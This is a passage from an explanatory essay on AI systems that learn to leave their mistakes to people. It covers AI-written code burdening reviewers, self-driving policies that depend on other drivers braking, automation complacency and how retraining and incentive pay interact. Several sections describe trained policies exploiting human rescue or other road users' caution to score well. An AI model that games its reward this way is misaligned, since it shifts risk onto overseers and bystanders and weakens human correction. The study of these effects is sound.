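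Most respondents would put off reviewing an AI-written change if its description was vague (64.9%), and about half would do so if it was very large and not divided into parts, or if it changed the program's behaviour without adding tests (51.0% each). When reorganised code had passed the automatic tests and was supposed to behave exactly as before, 52.3% were likely to accept it without further explanation if a person had written it, but only 19.7% if an AI had. The question about AI always came second and asked specifically about a human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of authorship.

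The person who submits the change creates much of this work. A developer can ask an assistant for a large change and send it to a colleague without reading it. The developer gets credit for being productive, and the colleague has to work out whether the code is right. This is moral hazard in the economists' original sense, between two people, and it would occur even if the assistant had been trained perfectly.

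In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and received 2,590 survey responses at a large software company. They found signs that code assistants leave mistakes to users and reviewers. Among respondents, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI assistants, and 22% found it easier. Also, 49% said code authors had become less able to explain their own changes, while 26% said they had become more able.

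Their answers about the code itself were mixed. Of the respondents, 40% said that subtly incorrect code had become more common, and 26% said it had become rarer. But for problems that the author should have caught, 35% saw more and 28% saw fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If assistants had learned to leave avoidable mistakes to reviewers, one might expect a clearer increase here, although developers may have caught many of those mistakes before submitting the code.

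These studies show that work has moved from writing code to reviewing it, but not that an assistant's policy learned to move it, because they don't compare assistants with different training or report how the repaired changes were scored. Higher targets, larger changes or inattentive developers could increase review work without any change in the policy. Composer's broken calls and unnecessary questions are better evidence of learning, although they came from one company and involved no reviewers.

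### Could agents do the reviewing?

If agents review code better than people do, reviewers needn't take on this work at all. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents are already better reviewers and that companies should stop requiring a person to review every change.

Code reviews are meant to find faults, enforce a common style, and keep a team informed about its code. Monperrus argues that agents can do all three more cheaply. A person reads the lines that changed, while an agent can also examine the complete files, the tests, and the history of every function involved. It can then write and test a fix, at any hour and without getting tired.

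Monperrus also argues that requiring people to review AI-written code provides little protection. The code looks plausible and passes its tests, so a reviewer with a long queue approves it. Faster agents make the queue longer and the reviews more superficial. Developers at large organisations already spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent check routine changes, and that people review only cases where the agent is uncertain, the risk is high or the law requires a named person to take responsibility.

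Monperrus's position paper reports no new experiments. Part of its evidence is that agents can resolve more than 80% of the problems in SWE-bench. That benchmark measures whether an agent can write code that passes tests, not whether it can find faults in someone else's code. The maintainers' rejections also show that passing tests isn't enough to make a change ready to merge. The paper's other evidence is more relevant, and includes a system whose review comments were at least comparable to those of trained people on a significant part of its evaluation set.

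The company that He and colleagues studied moved partway toward this arrangement. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to 84% as human review declined, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise. This mildly supports Monperrus's case, but companies don't reverse every faulty change, and the study had no data on outages or on how hard the code would be to maintain.

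In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% said it had made them worse. Yet those who used AI for reviewing didn't find it easier to keep up. This suggests that adding an AI reviewer isn't enough to clear the queue. It doesn't show that AI review fails to save time, because people with the longest queues may have been the most likely to try it.

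Monperrus acknowledges that an agent may approve faulty code without expressing doubt, and that it may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code if both come from the same family. To address missed faults, Monperrus proposes requiring several independent agents to agree, preferably using different models, and training them to say when they don't know.

Replacing the human reviewer with an agent also leaves the training problem in place if training still credits the assistant with the repaired result.

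## Do self-driving systems leave danger to other road users?

In simulators, some self-driving systems have learned to move into gaps that open only because another car brakes. On public roads, Waymo's robotaxis crash much less often than human drivers, but a crash rate doesn't measure how often other people had to brake or swerve to prevent one.

Suppose a driverless car has to join a busy road. Waiting for a safe gap earns a reward of 8. Pushing in earns 10 if the driver behind brakes in time and −100 if not. If drivers brake in time in a share b of cases, pushing in is worth

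10b − 100(1 − b) = 110b − 100

Pushing in is worth more than waiting once b, the probability that the other driver brakes, exceeds about 98.2%. At 99%, pushing in is worth 8.9 points, so training favours it even though one attempt in a hundred ends in a crash. The logs of the other 99 show a completed merge and no collision. Subtracting 1 point whenever another driver has to brake would lower the value to 7.91, making waiting the better choice.

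### Traffic that always brakes and traffic that never does

Engineers choose how the other cars in a simulator react, so they set b. Pushing in is worth 10 if simulated traffic always brakes and −100 if it never reacts, even where a real driver would have eased off without trouble.

In *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Saxena, Bae and colleagues (2019) trained a car to change lanes before a dead end. The other cars were 4 metres long and 0.5 to 3 metres apart. The car learned to edge into the next lane repeatedly until it found room to move in. Its reward covered its lane, speed, smoothness and progress, but not the braking it caused in other cars.

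Some of the simulated drivers were more cooperative than others, but all braked for a car directly in front of them. The learning car changed lanes successfully in 90% of tests with cooperative drivers and 87% with aggressive ones. The gap may be so small because even the aggressive drivers gave way once the car was far enough into their lane, which a distracted real driver might not do.

Replaying recorded traffic has the opposite problem, because it can cause collisions after a manoeuvre that would have been fine on a real road. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, collected 2,636 scenarios in which a car departs from its recorded path in a way that other drivers could reasonably handle. When the surrounding vehicles repeated their recorded movements, the car was in a collision in 83.46% of scenarios. The researchers chose scenarios that call for a reaction, so this isn't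 the rate for ordinary traffic.

A policy trained on replayed traffic can't learn to depend on other drivers braking for it, because they never do. But engineers may choose replay for unrelated reasons. *DriveMLP* (2026) uses it because the reward compares the car's path with the one a human driver took, and that comparison stops making sense if the surrounding traffic behaves differently.

Mixing reactive and recorded traffic may work better than using either alone. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found the most robust performance when half the surrounding agents reacted and half followed the recording.

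A planner's score also depends on how the traffic around it reacts. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the rule-based traffic in a common driving test with traffic that had learned to react. Neither of these two planners was changed, but on the harder scenarios the score of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, fell from 75.19 to 67.33, while that of Diffusion-Planner, a learned one, rose from 68.83 to 75.70. The rule-based traffic wasn't always more accommodating than the learned traffic. In one example, a rule-based car forced its way through a junction where the learned version gave way.

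### Training among copies of the same policy

In *self-play*, one policy drives many or all of the cars in a simulation and learns from how they interact. A car that gets cut off is likely to brake, because it has also learned to avoid collisions. The policy may come to depend on cooperation that other drivers don't offer.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving policies through self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on real roads. They then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road, timed so that the two would collide if neither changed speed. No cars collided, but in 59% of the encounters the main-road car gave way to the side-road car, which should have waited. Hiding the line that marks where to yield changed the outcome in only one encounter.

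The reward penalised collisions but not failing to yield, so the policy learned to avoid crashes without learning which car should go first. This works when both cars run the policy, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait and might react too late. Sisask and colleagues list relying too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation as one likely reason their policies did worse than an earlier self-play system.

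The 59% figure doesn't show that the policy had learned to push in. The policy drove both cars, so whenever one copy gained, the other lost, and a policy that ignored priority might produce a similar split. In another simulator, Sisask and colleagues reviewed 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, the car had nobody to give way to, and in 24% it gave way but stopped in the wrong place. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

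Self-play policies can also struggle with unfamiliar traffic for reasons unrelated to politeness. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested a self-play policy in 1,000 difficult scenarios with several kinds of traffic. It scored 59.53 out of 100 among copies of itself, 46.69 among rule-based cars and 38.81 among cars replayed from recordings. They conclude that self-play policies become too specialised in the traffic they trained with.

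A lower score in new traffic isn't enough to show that a policy had been relying on others to brake. The policy scored 44.34 with cautious traffic and 58.44 with aggressive traffic. If it had mainly learned to exploit drivers who give way, it should have done best among cautious drivers. These scores don't rule out exploitation, because slow traffic can also lower the score by blocking the road and keeping the car from reaching its goal.

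Other results are neutral or more favourable to self-play. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) cites a large self-play system whose policies performed well around kinds of road users that were absent from training. *DriveZero* (2026) found that self-play performed about as well as training a single car among replayed and rule-based traffic.

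Well-trained self-play policies can also be too timid. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *CounterPlay* that most of these policies' remaining failures happen because the car keeps giving way, or gets stuck, until time runs out. They go back to a point before the failure and let the policy try again in several driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. They then train it to imitate the best successful attempt.

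An attempt qualifies only if it doesn't cause another vehicle to crash or leave the road, or to do so sooner than it otherwise would have. This rule protects other road users from the worst outcomes, but it doesn't count braking. If two attempts succeed without harming anyone, the method ranks the one that arrives sooner higher, even if another car had to brake hard to make that possible. This could teach a timid policy to rely more on other drivers to avoid crashes, although Wei and colleagues' results don't show whether it did.

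### Some yielding is ordinary cooperation

A car that never depended on anyone else to slow down might never get through dense traffic. Human drivers make room for one another all the time, and it would be odd to count every instance as saving another driver from a mistake.

In *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) found that an agent trained in dense traffic from the start learned to stay still in the merging lane. It avoided collisions but never merged. They had to start it in lighter traffic and add cars gradually.

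Each simulated driver on the main road had a cooperation level c between 0 and 1, and gave way if

time for the merging car to arrive < c × time for the driver to arrive

A driver who is 4 seconds from the merge point and has a cooperation level of 0.5 gives way only to a car that will get there in less than 2 seconds. At a level of 0, the driver ignores the merging car until it is already in the way.

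The researchers compared their learned agents with planners that made fixed assumptions about other drivers. A planner that assumed everyone would give way merged fastest, while one that assumed nobody would give way was slowest and ran out of time most often. Both crashed in well over 1% of tests. A learned agent that estimated each driver's cooperation from their driving crashed in about 0.6% of tests, compared with 2% for one that made no such estimates. Bouton and colleagues give an example of an agent waiting for a cooperative driver and then merging in front.

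That agent depends on another driver to slow down, but this isn't necessarily offloading. If the driver loses one second and the merging car saves a minute, the two are better off overall. But if the driver has to brake hard so that the car can save two seconds, the car has left the driver with a risk it could easily have avoided. The study's reward didn't distinguish between these cases because it counted only collisions and how soon the car reached its goal.

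Training a driving policy among a wider range of drivers can make it less dependent on others responding in one particular way. In *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020) first trained an agent among rule-based cars. They then added trained agents to the traffic, trained new agents among them, and repeated the process. Agents from later rounds coped better with unfamiliar drivers than the agent trained only with rule-based cars. All the trained merging agents succeeded in more than 90% of tests, but they crashed in more than 2%.

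### Charging the car for other drivers' trouble

One way to allow normal merging but discourage pushing in is to make the car's score include the trouble it causes. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, proposed a formula for this. Their car already predicts how a human driver will respond to each of its possible moves. A selfish car can use that prediction to cut in, because it knows that the driver will brake. Sun and colleagues add a second term to the cost that the car tries to minimise:

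C<sub>R</sub> = C<sub>self</sub> + λ × max{0, C<sub>H</sub> − C<sub>alt</sub>}

C<sub>self</sub> is the car's own cost, which covers safety, speed, comfort and distance from its goal. C<sub>H</sub> is the human driver's cost given what the car does, and C<sub>alt</sub> is the lowest cost the driver could have had in some alternative situation. The weight λ sets how much the driver's loss matters. The maximum gives the car no credit for making the driver better off than in the alternative, so it can't offset harm at one moment with a benefit at another.

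Suppose a car's own penalty is 2 for merging in front of a driver and 5 for waiting. The driver's penalty is 1 with a clear road and 7 after having to brake for the car. If the car weights the driver's added penalty of 6 by λ, merging has a total penalty of 2 + 6λ, so the car merges if λ is below 0.5 and waits if it is above. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, raising λ made the car leave a larger gap when it merged, and in some cases merge behind the driver instead.

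The result also depends on the baseline used to measure the driver's inconvenience. Sun and colleagues consider a road without the car, a car that does everything it can to help the driver, and a car that keeps doing what it was doing. In a simple lane change, all three baselines lead to the same result because the driver carries on undisturbed in each.

The three comparisons give different results when a human driver wants to turn right into the path of a car that is going straight. If the car is compared with an absent car or one that is as helpful as possible, the driver could have turned at once, so making the driver wait counts as a loss and a courteous car slows down. If it is compared with a car that keeps its speed, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so the car isn't penalized for going first and doesn't slow down. This third comparison is closest to ordinary right of way here,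 but it could also excuse a car that was already driving too aggressively.

Human drivers seem to consider the inconvenience they cause others in a similar way. Sun and colleagues fitted cost functions to 100 lane changes recorded on a Californian motorway and tested them on another 53. Including the courtesy term brought the predicted paths closer to the drivers' actual paths. But the method needs a good model of the other driver's cost function, and the courtesy weight λ is hard to set. The method also considers only one other driver, and in one simulation a very courteous car backed up to block a third car so that the human driver could pass.

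Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, built a charge for disturbing traffic into training itself. Their method extends the driving study in which a car learned from a human supervisor's takeovers. It predicts how the car's current action will affect the average speed of the vehicles behind it, and defines the disturbance cost as

C = 1 − exp(−(v<sub>later</sub> − v<sub>now</sub>))

where v<sub>now</sub> is the average speed of the following vehicles and v<sub>later</sub> is their predicted average speed a short time later. The cost applies only when the car's acceleration crosses a threshold, so that the car doesn't pay for minor adjustments.

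The printed formula seems to have the wrong sign. If the following vehicles slow down by 1 unit, C is about −1.72, which would reward the car, and if they speed up by 1 unit, C is about 0.63. Huang and colleagues describe the cost as a way to discourage sudden braking, so they presumably intended the opposite sign.

The car's disturbance rate was 0.023 with the disturbance cost and 0.035 without it, and it reached its destination in 85% of tests either way. But the simulator recorded a disturbance whenever the car's own acceleration crossed the threshold, whether or not a following driver had to brake. The result is therefore direct evidence that the car drove more smoothly, but only indirect evidence that it made less trouble for others. The disturbance cost also covers only the vehicles behind the car, so it would miss a pedestrian who jumped back.

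The same experiments add support for the most striking result from the earlier driving study. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty for takeovers, their car also tended to drive straight toward the edge of the road, and it succeeded in only 2% of tests. A second team has now found the same behaviour, though again in a single run with one supervisor, and using the same simulator and a similar method.

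### What crash records can and can't show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans", November 2026).

This makes it unlikely that the cars create far more danger than human drivers and leave others to deal with it. Suppose other road users prevent 90% of the crashes that a human driver's mistakes would otherwise cause. If robotaxis made just as many dangerous mistakes per mile, other road users would have to prevent 98.2% of the resulting crashes for robotaxis to have 82% fewer crashes. This is possible, since people may keep their distance from a car with no driver, but it would take unusually good luck or care.

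A fleet with a low crash rate can still rely on other people to prevent crashes. A fleet that creates 10 dangerous situations per million miles, of which other people resolve 90%, has one crash per million miles. So does a fleet that creates 100 and depends on other people to resolve 99%. The second fleet leaves much more danger to others, and it would become far less safe if they paid less attention. Telling the two apart requires counting how often others had to brake hard or swerve.

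Knowing which car hit the other also does little to show who created the conflict. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 56 failures in one of their simulated tests, and in 11% of them their car had moved into another vehicle's lane and been hit from the side or from behind. A crash report might list this as a rear-end collision by the other driver. It is just as easy to wrongly blame a robotaxi that stops for a good reason and is hit by someone following too closely. To tell these cases apart, investigators need the speeds and positions from the seconds before the crash.

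Dangerous behaviour may not lead to a crash. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It told Fortune that there were no collisions or injuries. The data behind Waymo's 82% figure end in June, but incidents like these wouldn't have changed it because it counts only crashes with injuries.

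Regulators have examined other cases in which the danger fell on people outside the car. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a person has to supervise, after reports of six crashes in which a car using the system ran a red light and collided with other vehicles. The same month, the agency began investigating Waymo after one of the company's cars drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. Waymo recalled its software that December.

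A car that passes a stopped school bus depends on children not stepping out in front of it. But neither the bus incidents nor the freeway incidents show that training taught the cars to rely on other people's caution. They may have resulted from ordinary errors that happened to endanger others, such as the software failing to recognise the situation or its designers leaving out a rule.

Better evidence should be obtainable, because a car can record much of what happens around it. Huang and colleagues note that onboard cameras and laser sensors can measure the speed of surrounding traffic. A company could use such records to count how often another vehicle brakes hard within a few seconds of the company's car merging, and compare that with how often it happens when human drivers merge on the same roads.

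### What is known about training on drivers' takeovers?

When a driver takes over from a driver-assistance system, the car can record exactly when it happened and what the driver did. Companies therefore have better data on these takeovers than on other road users braking to avoid the car. As with the delivery robot, whether the data makes a system more careful depends on how engineers score the takeovers.

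Companies have said little publicly about how they do this. In the release notes for a 2023 version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla invited drivers to send a voice message after an intervention to help improve the system. Tesla was evidently collecting information about takeovers, but it didn't explain in the notes whether or how takeovers affected training. Cursor has described which failures its coding model's reward missed and how it fixed them, but a search of recent research on driving found no similarly detailed account from a company with cars on the road.

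Drivers can't tell from a car's behaviour alone whether it has learned to rely on them to correct its mistakes. A car that drifts toward the edge of its lane until the driver steers may have trained on trips where drivers always corrected it. It may also have misread the lane markings, or its designers may have set it to tolerate small drifts to make the ride smoother.

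## What happens when people stop catching the mistakes?

More mistakes cause harm, even if the AI system hasn't changed. A system that learned to take risks while people caught 95% of its failures will keep taking them when people catch only 50%. Such a drop could easily happen, because people tend to check a machine less closely the more reliable it seems. Retraining can make the system careful again, but only if enough of the missed failures reach the training data and count against the choices that caused them.

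### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 pieces of AI-written work a day. If one in ten is faulty, the reviewer sees about ten faults a day and knows what they look like. If one in 1,000 is faulty, a fault appears about once every ten days. A reviewer who approved everything unread would then be right 99.9% of the time and might never learn about the faulty ones.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automating the routine part of a job leaves a person to watch for the rare cases the designers couldn't automate. But even motivated people struggle to watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. They also lose the skills they need in an emergency, because the machine now does the work that kept them in practice.

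In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments that followed. They explain automation complacency mainly in terms of attention. It appears when other tasks compete with monitoring, and it affects experts as well as beginners. They closely relate it to automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

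Software developers report a similar loss of skill. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from developers' online discussions, describes a feedback loop. Large volumes of AI-written code lead reviewers to hurry, so they learn less from each review and their later reviews get worse. These are developers' opinions, and nobody measured the decline.

### Experiments with recruiters, radiologists and programmers

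In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people are less attentive when the AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants were good enough at maths to interview. The applicants' data came from an international survey that had tested their maths, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

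Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations that were right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and they knew roughly how accurate their AI was. After 12 practice applications, they judged 32 more without feedback. The results below leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check and adjust for differences between the groups.

| Accuracy of the AI | Recruiters followed it | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
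|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Nearly 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent much longer. The worse AI seems to have prompted extra work, and there is little sign that the better one made people less attentive than usual.

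The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, the group with the worse AI did better, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, also points out that the two groups read differently worded descriptions of their AI, so both the wording and the accuracy figures may have affected them. He expects the difference in time to replicate, but not the difference in accuracy.

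The table also allows a rough estimate of the catch rates. On a yes-or-no question, every rejected recommendation either corrects a mistake or introduces one. Recruiters with the 85% AI rejected 26 of every 100 recommendations and ended up about 11 points less accurate than the AI alone, so about 8 of those rejections must have corrected a mistake and about 18 introduced one. The AI made 15 mistakes per 100, so the recruiters caught about half. The same calculation for the 75% AI gives a catch rate of about 95%.

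That is a large difference, but attention may not explain all of it. The worse AI's additional mistakes may have been easier to spot.

Doctors can also miss an AI's mistakes when those mistakes are common. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms and saw suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

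Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These results don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals diagnosed less accurately with wrong AI advice than they had at baseline, without AI.

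AI can also direct people's attention to the wrong problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study of expert programmers who received AI-written code reviews. With the reviews, the programmers found more of the minor faults but no more of the serious ones, and they didn't save any time.

Superficial approval is common in code review generally. Studies cited in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) classified 14% of reviews as shallow and found that 64.7% of proposed changes received no comments. Reviewers may have read some of those changes without commenting, though, and the figures don't show whether reviewers read less closely when an assistant is more reliable.

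### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

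The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier positions each time, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such an emergency, because false alarms could otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no alert when it began. After that, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gradually. It was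 travelling at 39 mph when the driver took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before the impact.

The driver's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward it. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up with one second left. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time.

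The driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. The investigators called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and cited research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail. But she had also chosen to stream a show, and a single crash can't show how much the car's past reliability influenced that choice.

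Uber also turned off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own software was driving, because Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

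About five months before the crash, Uber also reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The remaining driver had to log events on a tablet as well as watch the road. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, even though the company had already identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone policy. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

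The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the car. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Uber later put a second person back in each car, switched Volvo's safety systems back on and installed cameras that alert drivers when they look away for several seconds.

Drivers of ordinary cars can become inattentive too. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. Both cars could steer and adjust their speed but needed constant supervision.

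The Tempe crash shows the danger of designing a system to rely on people to catch its mistakes when nobody measures or maintains the rate at which they do. Engineers wrote the braking rule themselves, so the crash isn't evidence of learned reliance. But a policy that learned to rely on people has the same weakness, and its designers may not know about it.

### How a lower catch rate affects a trained policy

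The delivery robot learned to take the fast route while a supervisor caught 95% of its failures. Suppose the supervisor grows complacent and now catches only 50%. By the formula derived earlier, the fast route is now worth

−1 + 10.9 × 0.5 = 4.45

The careful route is still worth 8, but the robot keeps taking the fast one because its policy hasn't changed. Uncaught failures rise from 5 to 50 per 1,000 trips.

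One failure in ten trips is frequent enough to keep most supervisors alert. They are more likely to become complacent if the fast route fails only once in 1,000 trips. Suppose it does, but each uncaught failure carries a penalty of 10,000. The fast route is then worth about 9.50 at a catch rate of 95% and 4.99 at 50%. The robot faces almost the same choice as before, but its supervisor now has far fewer failures to keep them alert.

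The catch rate can also fall even when the remaining reviewers are as careful as before, because people may review a smaller share of the work. This happened at the software company that doubled its output of changes. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University's business school warns that companies will always be tempted to remove human reviewers, because paying for both people and AI agents costs more.

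### What retraining can and can't restore

Retraining on the new trips should make the robot careful again if the data includes every missed failure. But some failures may be recorded as successes. A damaged parcel might arrive on time and score 10, and the customer might complain only after the retraining, or never.

Let m be the share of missed failures that engineers record and count against the fast route. If the others score 10, then at a catch rate of 50% the fast route appears to be worth

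9.95 − 5.5m

| Share of missed failures recorded and attributed | Apparent value of the fast route | Retraining favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.45 | Careful |
| 50% | 7.20 | Careful |
| 25% | 8.58 | Fast |
| 0% | 9.95 | Fast |

The careful route looks better only if engineers record and correctly attribute more than about 35% of the missed failures. If they record none, the fast route looks even better than it did under close supervision, because an unnoticed failure scores 10 and a caught one scores 9.

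Penalizing the robot for each rescue doesn't solve this, because the supervisor now rescues it less often. A penalty of 20 was enough to keep the robot on the careful route when the supervisor caught 95% of failures. If the catch rate falls to 50% and all the missed failures are recorded as successes, the fast route appears to have a value of 8.95. Retraining would then teach the robot to switch from the careful route to the fast one.

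A robot can't learn from a recorded failure if engineers blame only the supervisor and leave the trip out of its training data. For example, investigators may correctly report that the supervisor was looking at a phone, and the engineers may then treat the accident as a staffing problem. But the robot's mistake was also a cause, and retraining can address only that mistake.

Even if every failure is recorded, old data can also outweigh the new. When engineers combine trips from before and after the supervisor became complacent, the careful route scores higher only if at least 28% of the trips come from the later period.

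Rare failures make this harder. If the fast route fails once in 1,000 trips and the supervisor misses half the failures, a batch of 1,000 trips has about a 61% chance of containing no missed failures. Retraining on such a batch would favour the fast route, even if the engineers kept honest records. They would need far more trips, or a simulator that produces failures more often.

Even successful retraining may not last if engineers keep scoring rescued trips as successes. A serious accident may make supervisors watch closely again. If this raises the catch rate above 82.6%, the fast route will once more score higher than the careful one, and the next round of training could bring back the carelessness.

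### Paying people to stay alert

A company might try to keep reviewers catching mistakes at the same rate by paying them for correct work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, found that this gets more expensive as AI errors become rarer. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a company may then adopt better AI more slowly, accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

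Paying people to check an AI's work becomes more expensive as the AI makes fewer mistakes, because checking changes the result less often. Suppose a careful check takes effort worth $1 to the reviewer and catches every error, and the reviewer earns a bonus whenever the final work is correct. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the reviewer's chance of earning the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 1% it must be at least $100, and at 0.1% at least $1,000. The company pays this bonus on every correct item, even though the AI got nearly all of them right by itself.

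Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this result. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results and reviewers are indifferent to risk, the expected payment W needed to sustain a given level of effort satisfies

E[W] ≥ C/p

where p is the AI's error rate and C depends on the level of effort. More elaborate pay schemes can slow the increase, but the cost still grows without limit as p approaches zero, provided that pay depends only on whether the final work is correct.

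That last condition leaves room for some solutions. A company that keeps the AI's drafts could pay reviewers only when they correct a real error. In the example, paying $1,000 per correction at an error rate of 0.1% would cost an average of $1 per item. But someone would have to confirm that each correction was needed, and a reviewer might go weeks without earning anything. Yin and colleagues instead propose planting known errors and paying a bonus for catching them, so that the incentive doesn't depend on how often the AI fails.

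In an experiment with 180 people, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that redesigning their financial incentive significantly reduced their overreliance on AI advice. It also warns that a badly designed incentive can make decisions worse.

### When fewer errors still mean less harm

Less checking doesn't always mean more harm. If a new AI system makes far fewer mistakes, fewer may get through even though people catch a smaller share of them. Suppose the error rate changes from p₁ to p₂ and the catch rate from c₁ to c₂. If the uncaught mistakes are equally harmful on average, the new system does less harm when

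p₂(1 − c₂) < p₁(1 − c₁)

If people catch 50% of a system's mistakes instead of 95%, they miss ten times as large a share, so the error rate must fall by 90%, say from 10% to 1%, to keep the harm the same. If it falls to 0.5%, the harm halves. Below 0.5%, the system would do less harm than before even if nobody checked it.

If the remaining mistakes are more serious, each side of the inequality has to be multiplied by its own average harm per uncaught mistake. An AI system that no longer makes spelling mistakes but still occasionally deletes a database has a much lower error rate, yet it may do almost as much damage.

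The recruiters' results don't meet the condition. The better AI made 40% fewer mistakes, but by the rough estimate above, recruiters missed about half of them, compared with one in twenty of the worse AI's. So about seven mistakes per 100 decisions got through with the better AI, and about one with the worse AI.

Even so, the two groups made almost the same number of correct decisions, because recruiters with the worse AI also rejected more of its correct recommendations. A full comparison has to count the errors that people introduce. If f is the share of correct outputs that people wrongly change, the total error rate is

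p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

Collins uses the experiment to argue that companies should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert. The better AI was right about 85% of the time by itself, but recruiters who used it were right only 74.4% of the time.

Another option is to give people only the cases where they are likely to help. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when an AI's prediction was confident. The best arrangement they identified let the AI decide those cases alone and gave people the uncertain ones. This depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, since nobody would check its confident mistakes.

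## When is it reasonable to leave mistakes to people?

Leaving a mistake to a person can be reasonable when the person can catch it more easily than the system can avoid it. But the person has to know that they are responsible for the case and have the time and skill to deal with it, and someone has to count their effort when comparing the two options.

For example, software that enters invoices into a company's accounts may be unable to read a smudged total, but a clerk can phone the supplier and find out in four minutes.

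### The least-cost avoider

Economists call the party who can prevent an accident most cheaply the *least-cost avoider*. Suppose two barges are about to collide, and the collision would cost 10,000. One barge can change course for 100 and the other for 300. Only the first should turn, since a second turn would add cost without preventing anything.

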